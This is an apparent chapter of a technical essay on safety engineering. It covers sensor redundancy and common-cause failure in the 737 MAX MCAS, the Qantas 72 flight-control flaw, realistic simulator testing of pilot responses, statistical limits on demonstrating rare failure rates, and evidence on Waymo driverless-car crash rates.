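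The limit on activations makes this arrangement much safer than the original. But if the aircraft is safe without MCAS, keeping it running on a single sensor brings little benefit. Disabling it after either kind of sensor failure would have been simpler for pilots to understand, though they would have lost MCAS, and perhaps speed trim, more often.

### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose that a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If two such sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is

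*1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion*

Now suppose that 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both sensors. The chance of a shared failure is

*1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million*

Shared causes now account for almost all double failures, and the total is about 1,000 times higher than before. If losing both sensors were catastrophic, the design would miss the one-in-a-billion target by a factor of 100. It would meet the target only if shared causes accounted for no more than about one sensor failure in 10,000.

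Adding a third identical sensor does not solve this problem if the shared cause disables all three. Three independent failures are very unlikely, but the shared cause would keep the total chance of losing every sensor at about 1 in 10 million. Engineers gain more by reducing what the sensors have in common, for example by using different kinds of instrument, separate wiring and different maintenance staff.

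Comparing sensors also cannot reveal an error that they share. If a workshop calibrated both of a 737's angle-of-attack sensors with the same misadjusted instrument, both could read 21 degrees too high. The FAA considers it very unlikely that both sensors would fail alike at the same moment, and its reply to commenters concentrated on damage such as bird strikes. But a calibration error can be present before take-off, so the sensors need not fail at the same moment. The limit on authority is important because it works even when the comparison misses the fault.

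A different kind of measurement would help more. According to *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023), the original high-speed version of MCAS also required a high g-force before acting, and Boeing omitted this check at low speed. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor does not change the g-force, so on this account Boeing removed an independent safeguard when it increased MCAS's authority.

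### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. Each of its three air-data units supplied its own angle-of-attack value. One of them began to send brief false readings, or spikes. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down sharply. The force threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

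According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the other two units worked normally throughout, so the sensors had not suffered a common-cause failure. The error was in how the computers combined the three values.

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values, which excludes a single wild reading. For angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2 because of airflow effects where the sensors were mounted. The computers compared all three values, and if unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, they ignored the new data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without checking them, so they could accept a second spike if it was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first one began.

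On this flight, one of the three angle readings was 50.6 degrees. The average came to 26 degrees, high enough for the computers to push the nose down to prevent a stall. The middle reading would have been normal.

Airbus had rewritten this part of the software in 1991 and 1992, after flight tests exposed a problem with the first version. Design reviews, the safety assessment, simulations and further tests all missed the new flaw. Neither Airbus nor the maker of the air-data unit had seen a unit produce repeated spikes, so nobody looked for their effects. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by working systematically through every kind of input, especially where the software switched from the remembered value back to live data.

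The computers' safeguards filtered out almost all the spikes on this flight, and in 2006 the same unit had produced spikes for half an hour without affecting the aircraft's path. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, this was the only known case in which the flaw moved an aircraft. The ATSB rated the event hazardous, not catastrophic, and found that its frequency was within the certification limit, even though more than 100 people were injured on this one flight.

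Limits on the authority of the two functions that pushed the nose down also helped. One did not operate at low speed, and the other had no effect within 500 feet of the ground. The ATSB concluded that a much worse outcome was very unlikely. Airbus later redesigned the software to remove the flaw.

### When the pilot and the machine disagree

The captain of Qantas 72 correctly pulled back on his sidestick as soon as the nose dropped. The computers had priority over his input, so the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and it fell 150 feet. The same thing happened in a second, milder dive less than three minutes later.

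On the 737 MAX, the pilots' electric trim switches always override the computer's trim commands. Curran and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, object to any fixed priority, because either the pilot or the machine may be wrong. They simulated take-offs with the original and the redesigned MCAS. In some runs they fed the system false angle-of-attack readings for 20 seconds, and in others a simulated pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

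The redesigned MCAS coped with the false readings, but it could move the stabilizer only once, which was not enough to recover the aircraft when the pilot caused the stall. The original MCAS did recover the aircraft from that stall, after some loss of height. The researchers propose an "arbiter" that estimates the angle of attack from other measurements, checks the sensors against this estimate, and then decides whether the pilot or MCAS should have control.

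The stall result is a weak criticism of the new MCAS. Boeing intended MCAS to make the column heavier at high angles of attack, not to rescue an aircraft from a pilot who keeps pulling back. FAA (2020), a preliminary version of the agency's summary, reports that tests confirmed acceptable stall behaviour with and without MCAS. The paper also says that the original design had no switch for cutting off MCAS, although the crews of Lion Air 043 and Ethiopian 302 used one.

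In some situations, an automated system should override the human operator. The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. It projects the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and there is almost no time left to pull up, the system rolls the wings level and climbs, then returns control to the pilot. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness in hard turns, when better training or displays would not have helped.

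The difference between this system and MCAS is partly in the cost of a mistake. If *p* is the probability that the machine is right when it conflicts with the person, the machine should have priority when

*p × harm of wrongly following the person > (1 − p) × harm of wrongly following the machine*

An unnecessary pull-up usually startles the pilot and spoils a manoeuvre, but failing to pull up when necessary is fatal. If that failure is 1,000 times as harmful, the system should override the pilot even if it is right in only one of every 500 conflicts between them. The system also acts briefly and at the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying properly.

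Wrongly giving priority to either the pilot or the original MCAS could destroy the aircraft, so the choice depended mainly on which was more likely to be right. Airliners hardly ever reach the angle of attack at which MCAS should operate. When a pilot in an ordinary climb kept trimming against MCAS, a false reading was much more likely than an approaching stall, so giving priority to the pilot was the better rule.

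An arbiter could in principle do better than a fixed rule by judging each conflict on the evidence. But it would need reliable evidence from a source other than the suspect sensor, and a flaw in its logic could give control to the wrong side. Curran and colleagues' safest option is for the arbiter to discard doubtful data, which prevents MCAS from acting. Boeing's sensor comparison already prevents this when the two readings differ, so an arbiter would help mainly when both sensors are wrong together.

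### What people still have to do

Design can replace human oversight of a particular fault if the machine can detect the fault itself and stays safe with the affected function switched off. The FAA also applied this approach to a fault outside the accident scenario. While reviewing MCAS, the FAA and Boeing found that an extremely unlikely computer fault could also move the stabilizer, and pilots had to stop the movement in time. Boeing added the cross-check between computers so that safety after such a fault would no longer depend on the crew's reaction time.

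Even with MCAS off, a false angle-of-attack reading can set off other alerts, so the pilots still need the unreliable airspeed checklist. Shutting down a function is safe only if the people who take over can manage without it, which the crew of Air France 447 could not do.

Driverless vehicles have no one on board to take over, so their designers have to choose a safe state in advance. Stopping is often best, but where to stop depends on the surroundings. A Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software tried to pull over after a collision.

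Other work falls to mechanics and engineers on the ground. When a disagreement between sensors disables MCAS, mechanics have to repair the system before the aircraft can carry passengers again. The FAA also required a test of both sensors on every grounded aircraft, and the sensor's repair manual now includes a final independent check for calibration errors. Engineers have to choose the thresholds and write the logic that compares the sensors, as Airbus did for the A330.

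These people have hours or months to find a mistake, whereas a pilot may have only seconds, so it is usually better to give them the work. But an engineer's mistake affects every aircraft that uses the software, and the one in the A330 went unnoticed for 16 years.

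## What makes a test realistic

Airbus tested the A330's flight control software before delivery but missed the flaw because no test included the kind of repeated spikes from an air-data unit that later occurred in service. Boeing had pilots assess unintended MCAS operation in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading that later caused it in flight.

### Boeing's simulator evaluation

Boeing graded the hazard in an engineering simulator, a type that manufacturers use to develop a design. The test team moved the stabilizer directly, at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the nose dropped and the control column became heavier. After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator with motion, and Boeing kept the "major" grade.

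Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause. One test can then cover several possible causes, such as a failed sensor, a computer fault or damaged wiring, if pilots experience the same thing each time. But a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing's test included none of these, and neither did the written safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

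The FAA already required that crews be able to understand alerts even when several appear together. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to require that, when a safety assessment relies on pilots to correct a failure immediately, Boeing and other airliner manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany it.

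Comparing Boeing's evaluation with the accident flights suggests six conditions for a realistic test:

1. The testers inject the fault where it would start in service.
2. Everything that the fault can affect is connected and working.
3. The people in the test are typical of those who will use the system.
4. They do not know which fault is coming, or when.
5. The workload and surroundings match those of actual use.
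6. The software, manuals and training are the ones that customers will get.

### Starting with the sensor

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure in a test to see what the system and its users do. For MCAS, testers could have added 21 degrees to the left sensor's reading before a simulated take-off and left everything else connected. The stick shaker would have started at lift-off, and the captain's speed and altitude readings would have differed from the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer. The aircraft's own software would have produced these effects without the testers having to list them in advance, whereas moving the stabilizer directly would have shown only the effects they had already thought of.

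This method works only if the simulator runs the aircraft's real software or an accurate copy. A test of MCAS also needed a pilot using the trim switches, because without that input, MCAS would have responded to a stuck sensor by moving the stabilizer only once. The danger came from the interaction of the sensor, software and pilot, so separate tests of each might have missed it.

A false stall warning can distract pilots even when the aircraft is flying normally, and Boeing's evaluation had left out this kind of distraction. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 professional pilots flew a simulated light aircraft alone while pressing a button in response to spoken numbers. In one of eight scenarios, a bird hit the angle-of-attack sensor and set off a stick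 shaker and a continuous false stall alarm. The pilots did not have to correct anything, yet their average performance on the number task suffered about as much as when heavy cargo shifted and they had to regain control. The researchers thought a real emergency would probably startle pilots more than their simulator did.

Interactions between automatic functions can also confuse pilots. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, describes a French simulator experiment in which controllers told pilots to speed up and descend quickly. The automation levelled the aircraft off to stop it from going too fast. Only seven of the 16 pilots worked out what had happened and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. When the display showed the conflict, all the pilots responded correctly. Many of them had little experience of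 automation, so airline crews might have done better.

GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) advises manufacturers to check their assumptions about crews with each system on its own and with the rest of the flight deck connected, including unchanged systems. Manufacturers also need to test a wide range of faults, because a sensor can read too high by a constant amount, jump, drift, freeze or send spikes. Simulated signals are easy to produce, so testers can include fault patterns that nobody has yet reported.

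### Typical users

Test pilots can describe an aircraft's behaviour precisely and are well prepared if something goes wrong. They are less useful for predicting what airline crews will do because, as Cardosi and colleagues point out, experts diagnose problems differently from less expert people.

*Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight test pilots with eight airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. All 16 had been A320 captains. The table shows their average reaction times.

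| Event | Test pilots | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shear warning on take-off | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Stabilizer fault message on approach | 5.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Blocked airspeed probes in the climb | 23.4 seconds | 42.6 seconds |

Only the difference for blocked probes was statistically significant. The other two events came with a clear alert, but with blocked probes the pilots had to realise for themselves that the displayed speed did not fit the aircraft's behaviour. The test pilots also held the nose angle more accurately during the wind shear and the airspeed failure. The results suggest that test pilots may be adequate stand-ins when the aircraft announces a fault clearly, but not when the crew has to diagnose it. Crews had to diagnose the MCAS failure because MCAS had no alert of its own and the failure came with misleading speed readings.

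The study was small, and the test pilots had about 3,400 more flying hours on average, so general flying experience may explain part of the difference. The researchers had also told both groups how to handle unexpected events, so neither was completely unprepared.

The pilots' nationality is more contentious. Cardosi and colleagues report that when the FAA evaluates training needs with pilots at the controls, it usually uses two or three crews in addition to its own pilots. The FAA staff they interviewed welcomed the use of airline pilots, but several saw problems with including pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA does not control those pilots' training, and some may be reluctant to admit difficulty, so a failure would be hard to interpret. A more varied group would also have to be larger to show reliable patterns.

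These concerns are reasonable when the FAA is setting training requirements for American airlines, but less persuasive when a manufacturer is classifying a hazard on an aircraft it sells worldwide. Cardosi and colleagues cite a study in which pilots who spoke English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because of the technical words in the handbook. Excluding such pilots makes test results more consistent but leaves out people who will have to deal with the fault. Both 737 MAX accidents involved airlines outside the United States.

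### No warning

The FAA wrote its guidance on response delays for test pilots, who deliberately wait before correcting a malfunction to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would need. According to GAMA, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this guidance as a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel objected that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one.

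An experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams shows how much rehearsal can affect a test's result. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies, first as pilots practise them in training. All 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

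*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that pilots took longer to respond to emergencies (a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off) when the event surprised them. Zheng and colleagues note that reactions varied little between pilots when the setting was familiar. A rehearsed test can therefore produce consistent, reassuring results that do not carry over to a real flight.

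Casner's team did not separate surprise from unfamiliar circumstances or report checking how surprised the pilots were. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment to address these problems in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots practised stall recoveries in a simulator and then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. The simulator produced the stall identically each time, with a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and a trim change that raised the nose.

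The researchers hid the unexpected stall by telling the pilots that this part of the session was about illusions of movement. Just before the stall, they asked the pilots to rate their sickness on a scale next to the throttles, so that the pilots were looking away from their instruments. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. Looking away may explain some of the difference. But these pilots had practised the recovery minutes earlier, and airline pilots who last practised it months ago might do worse. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

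Warning people in advance can also make their responses unrealistically fast. Cardosi and colleagues describe an early simulation of a collision-avoidance system in which pilots took one to seven seconds to act on a command to climb or descend. With a later version they took less than two seconds, but it had warned them about the other aircraft 40 seconds before the command, and they received several commands during the session. Early notice is a good feature if the system provides it in service, but the design looks safer than it is if only the testers provide it.

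The same review summarises older simulator studies that recommended allowing pilots eight to 11 seconds to respond to urgent alerts in general. Pilots needed two to three seconds to notice the alert, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to start doing it. After three seconds, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer only about 0.8 degrees of its full 2.5, so pilots who respond that quickly in a test never experience the full movement.

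### Workload, surroundings and training

On Lion Air 610, the first officer read a checklist between radio calls while the captain countered MCAS. A test that leaves out radio calls, weather and navigation gives crews time they would not have on a real flight.

*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports a study in which Mike Gillen, a Boeing 737 captain and human-factors researcher, included this kind of pressure. Forty crews of two pilots from a major US airline each flew one of two simulated emergencies. In the low-altitude emergency, bad weather delayed the landing, and the crew began their approach with about 55 minutes of fuel. A landing-gear warning then made them abandon the approach. In the high-altitude emergency, ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and a stall warning appeared briefly, much as on Air France 447.

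Some crews had first received a briefing and spent an hour in a simulator practising how to stabilise the aircraft before diagnosing the problem. Evaluators scored each crew from 1 to 5, where 3 met the FAA's standard for an airline pilot's licence.

| Emergency | Crews without the training | Crews with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | 2.60 (10 crews) | 3.70 (10 crews) |
| High altitude | 2.67 (9 crews) | 3.72 (11 crews) |

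Every crew eventually recovered. All of them faced a startling event, so the study could not measure how much startle worsened their performance. It did find that a short course can raise crews from just below the licence standard to well above it. Manufacturers should therefore test crews who have had only the training that airlines will provide. For pilots moving to the 737 MAX, that was a few hours at a computer or tablet.

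The test equipment should also match the equipment in use. A simulator with a working AOA DISAGREE message would have given test crews help that most airline crews lacked. Similarly, Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, so Volvo's tests of that feature no longer applied to the car on the road.

Even a good simulator leaves out the danger, and Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator performance as the best case. McCollum reports in *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* that MITRE researchers instead searched five years of data from 30 million real flights for stalls and for cases of two aircraft coming too close. They found about 16,000 flight records, roughly one flight in 1,900.

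They used recordings of alerts and control inputs to time each step of the crew's response and to check whether the crew followed the procedure. They then compared the time taken with the time available to calculate the probability that a crew would fail through delay, error or both. McCollum gives no response times or error rates, so the article is better evidence that the method is feasible than that any particular assumption about pilots is correct.

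Flight records contain no crew responses to a function that is not yet in service, but manufacturers can use them to check whether simulator results are misleading. If crews recover from real stalls much more slowly than from simulated ones, manufacturers should add a margin to the times they measure in simulators.

### Weapons and medical devices

The US armed forces distinguish developmental testing from operational testing. In developmental testing, specialists check whether equipment meets its specification. US law describes operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Soldiers, pilots and mechanics from ordinary units operate and maintain the equipment, often against troops playing the enemy. The manufacturer's staff may take part only if they would also do so in combat. Major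 weapons must complete operational testing before full-rate production, and an office separate from the purchasing programme assesses the results.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing the final design with at least 15 people from each group of intended users, such as nurses and patients at home. The manufacturer's employees should not take part. Participants get the same kind of training as real users, then use the device without help in realistic surroundings. If someone makes a serious mistake, the testers look for the cause in the design. A test with 15 people is too small to show that a mistake is rare, but it can reveal a confusing screen or a badly placed button.

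Boeing's evaluation was closer to developmental testing, because it checked the response to a specified movement. In an operational test, an ordinary crew would have tried to complete a flight with a failed sensor. The military approach also has a weakness, because the most realistic tests tend to come late, when changing the design is expensive. The armed forces needed a simulator to test the F-35 fighter against air defences that they could not reproduce on a test range. The simulator took years longer to prepare than planned, and hundreds of the aircraft were already in service when the simulated missions ended in September 2023. Realistic early tests of parts of the design would reduce this problem, but the finished product would still need testing.

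### Danger, cost and repeatability

Manufacturers cannot test an unsuspecting airline crew in a real aircraft with a dangerous fault, so they need simulators. Regulators approve airline training simulators by comparing their behaviour with data from the real aircraft, but the comparison is only as reliable as the data. Landman and colleagues needed a special aerodynamic model to simulate a stall. In May 2019 Boeing corrected 737 MAX simulator software that had not accurately reproduced how hard the trim wheel could be to turn by hand. The Ethiopian crew had been unable to trim by hand two months earlier.

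A simulator's motion may also disorient pilots when it does not match what they see, according to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation. Testers therefore need to check the simulated forces, movements and warnings that matter for the fault being tested. Because real conditions are usually harder, failing in a well-checked simulator is strong evidence against a design, while passing is weaker evidence in its favour.

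Some questions can only be answered by testing the real machine, which engineers can do in stages. Test pilots can start at a safe height with a small fault and a switch that removes it, and increase the fault only after each result matches the prediction. Engineers can also run an automated system with its output disconnected while people or an older system stay in control. If they tested an emergency brake this way, they could record each time it would have stopped the car and check whether there was an obstacle. This would reveal false alarms without endangering anyone, but it would not show how drivers respond to sudden braking.

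A limited trial on public roads comes closer to actual use and needs a fallback in case the system fails. Uber's trial in Tempe relied on a human operator to take over, but this fallback failed because she was not watching the road. Uber should have tested the fallback as carefully as the automated system.

Thorough tests are expensive, which is a good reason to be selective about them. GAMA recommends more validation when the crew's task is critical, when the manufacturer is less sure how the crew will respond, and when the system is new, complex or closely connected to others. MCAS warranted a thorough test because it was new, was connected to several other systems and relied on the crew to respond quickly. If a simulator, its staff and two pilots cost $3,000 an hour, testing forty crews for four hours each would cost $480,000. That is much less than the tens of millions of dollars that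 Boeing's chief technical pilot had worried about losing the company if the FAA required more training.

Realistic tests can be repeated to some extent, because a simulator can produce exactly the same event every time, as Landman and colleagues showed. Crews will still differ, but those differences help show how the system will perform in service. The more serious problem is deciding what to do when one crew fails. Cardosi and colleagues found that the FAA had settled such questions by expert judgement without documenting the reasons. Writing down the criteria in advance would make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient failure as an exception.

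### A better evaluation of MCAS

Boeing needed to know whether ordinary crews could keep control if one angle-of-attack sensor read falsely high after take-off. A staged programme could have answered this without endangering passengers:

1. Engineers connect the flight control computers to simulated sensors and inject constant errors, jumps, drifts and spikes. A program trims as a pilot might, sometimes cancelling the whole movement and sometimes only part of it.
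2. Test pilots fly the real aircraft slightly out of trim at a safe height. Engineers compare the forces on the column and the trim wheel with those in the simulator.
3. Pilots who know about the fault try to recover in the simulator after delays of three, ten and 40 seconds. The longest delay is close to the airline pilots' average for blocked airspeed probes in the A320 study.
4. Airline crews who do not know about the fault fly what they believe is a study of a new departure route.
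5. Boeing repeats the tests after any design change that could affect the results, using the software, manuals and training that airlines will receive.

For the fourth stage, researchers would recruit crews with different amounts of experience from several countries. The crews would agree beforehand that the researchers might hide the purpose of the study, and would learn it afterwards. They would handle normal radio calls, weather and navigation during the test. Each crew would meet only one of four conditions, because the same fault cannot surprise a crew twice.

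| | Stabilizer behaves normally | Stabilizer moves nose-down |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors correct | Ordinary departure | Boeing's original evaluation |
| Left sensor reads 21 degrees high | Stick shaker and alerts, with MCAS disabled | Stick shaker, alerts and repeated MCAS commands |

This arrangement separates the effect of the alerts from that of the movement. If crews can manage each one alone but not both together, the combination is the problem, and Boeing's original evaluation could not have revealed that.

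The testers would record when the crew first trimmed, how much of the movement they cancelled, which checklist they opened and how hard they pulled. They would also note whether the aircraft was in trim when the crew used the cutout switches. Before the first flight, Boeing would have to set the criteria for keeping the "major" grade. A sensible criterion would require every crew to return to trimmed flight without exceeding the certification limits on control force. Boeing would have to reconsider the grade if even one properly trained crew lost control. It would still need other evidence that failures were rare enough, even if every crew succeeded.

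Boeing would probably have found the problem before recruiting any airline crews, because the first stage of testing needs no pilots. In a test with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading and one incomplete trim correction, the second nose-down command would have appeared in less than half a minute. In the Indonesian investigators' simulator sessions after the Lion Air crash, even pilots who knew what to expect could not hold altitude if they trimmed too briefly.

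## How much testing rare failures demand

A realistic test could have exposed the flaw in MCAS in under a minute. Showing that a design has no such flaw takes far longer, because a rare failure usually does not occur during testing. Suppose a fault destroys an aircraft once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. A flight-test programme of 2,000 hours would have a 2 per cent chance of revealing it.

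### The rule of three

Assume that a failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through *n* hours without one is *e^(−λn)*. If λ is high, a long clean record would be surprising, so testers can rule out high rates. By convention, they rule out every rate that would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

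*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate may still be anywhere between zero and 3/*n*.

*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing's test aircraft flew for over 2,000 hours before the FAA certified the model in October 2026, and that Boeing ran another 1,000 hours of ground tests. If a particular failure never occurred in 2,000 flight hours, the rule excludes only rates above 1.5 in 1,000 hours. Counting the ground tests as flights would lower the bound to 1 in 1,000 hours, the limit for a minor failure.

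| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with ten test aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 34,000 years |

An airline fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach the last figure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the programme would have to run more than 50% longer to reach the same bound. These figures assume that the test hours are as demanding as ordinary service, and the real bound is higher if they are less demanding.

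### Why debugging and faster tests fall short

Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure, and they noted that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

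Engineers usually fix the bugs they find during testing. This lowers the failure rate, so they might hope to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

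Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a system receives one input a minute, testing it at 1,000 times normal speed cuts the search for the last bug to between 19 and 66 years. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up nearly as much. Someone or something also has to check whether each answer is right.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the returns from testing diminish. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. In data the paper cites from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

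They also worked out what a clean record should lead someone to believe if they know nothing else about the system. After *t* hours without failure, the chance of getting through another *s* hours is

*t / (t + s)*

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Such a test cannot justify concluding that the system will probably run for a million hours unless the assessor already had good reason to believe it would.

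A good record with earlier products provides only a little of that reason. If a company's methods have succeeded on all of its *n* previous projects, a similar calculation gives a chance of success on the next one of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short, even if it closely resembles the others.

When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement did not cover software faults. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets that apply to the rest of the aircraft, but also concluded that nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate for complex software. Their objection is fair, but a target that no one can check would add little safety. Testing cannot support the belief that software fails so rarely, so it is more useful to ask what other evidence can.

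### 271 million driverless miles

Cars have a less demanding target than airliners. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, automated cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving constantly at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

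Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer, because the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can show whether injuries are more or less frequent than with human drivers.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but RAND's calculation assumed no deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

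The company has plenty of data on less severe crashes. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent rarer.

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the third of injury crashes that human drivers never report. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

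Critics did not consider the matter settled. Zipper (2026) was titled *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, but quoted a supporter who conceded that the analysis would be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published an independent comparison of highly automated cars and human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This made the cars' crash records more comparable to those of human drivers, who often don't report minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

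By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so the advantage there depends heavily on which crashes one includes.

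A second report that month, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, seemed to contradict these findings. Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York's professional drivers. The researchers acknowledged discrepancies in the city's data, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*.

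Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, points out that one crash accounts for a third of the statistical case. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of them bumped an empty Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 1. Excluding it would be unfair unless the researchers also excluded similar crashes from the professional drivers' record, but a result that depends so much on one event is weak. If there were three crashes in all, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times it because of chance alone.

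The report's choice of comparison is still worth taking seriously. Waymo and the IIHS both used human drivers in general as their benchmark, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas a robotaxi may replace a sober professional. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with sober professionals across a wide range of crashes. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than ordinary traffic in the same cities, but the evidence about deaths is thin. Other companies do not publish the mileage researchers would need to judge their cars.

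### Testing the dangerous moments

Most driving is uneventful, so testers can save time by focusing on dangerous moments. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such a set contains only crashes that people have had, so it would not include a car dragging a pedestrian while trying to pull over, as the Cruise car did.

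A high failure rate in difficult tests does not reveal how often the system will fail in use, because testers choose difficult situations far more often than they occur. They can correct for this by weighting each result by how common the situation really is:

*failures per mile = sum over all situations of (encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter)*

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car once every 10,000 miles. If a car passes 100,000 simulated encounters without hitting anyone, the rule of three puts its chance of failure below 3 in 100,000 per encounter. That is fewer than 0.3 crashes of this kind per 100 million miles, a limit that would have taken a billion miles of road driving to establish. But if such encounters are actually ten times as common, the limit per mile is ten times as high. The calculation also assumes that the simulator is accurate and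 that the list of situations is complete, since any situation missing from the list is treated as adding no risk.

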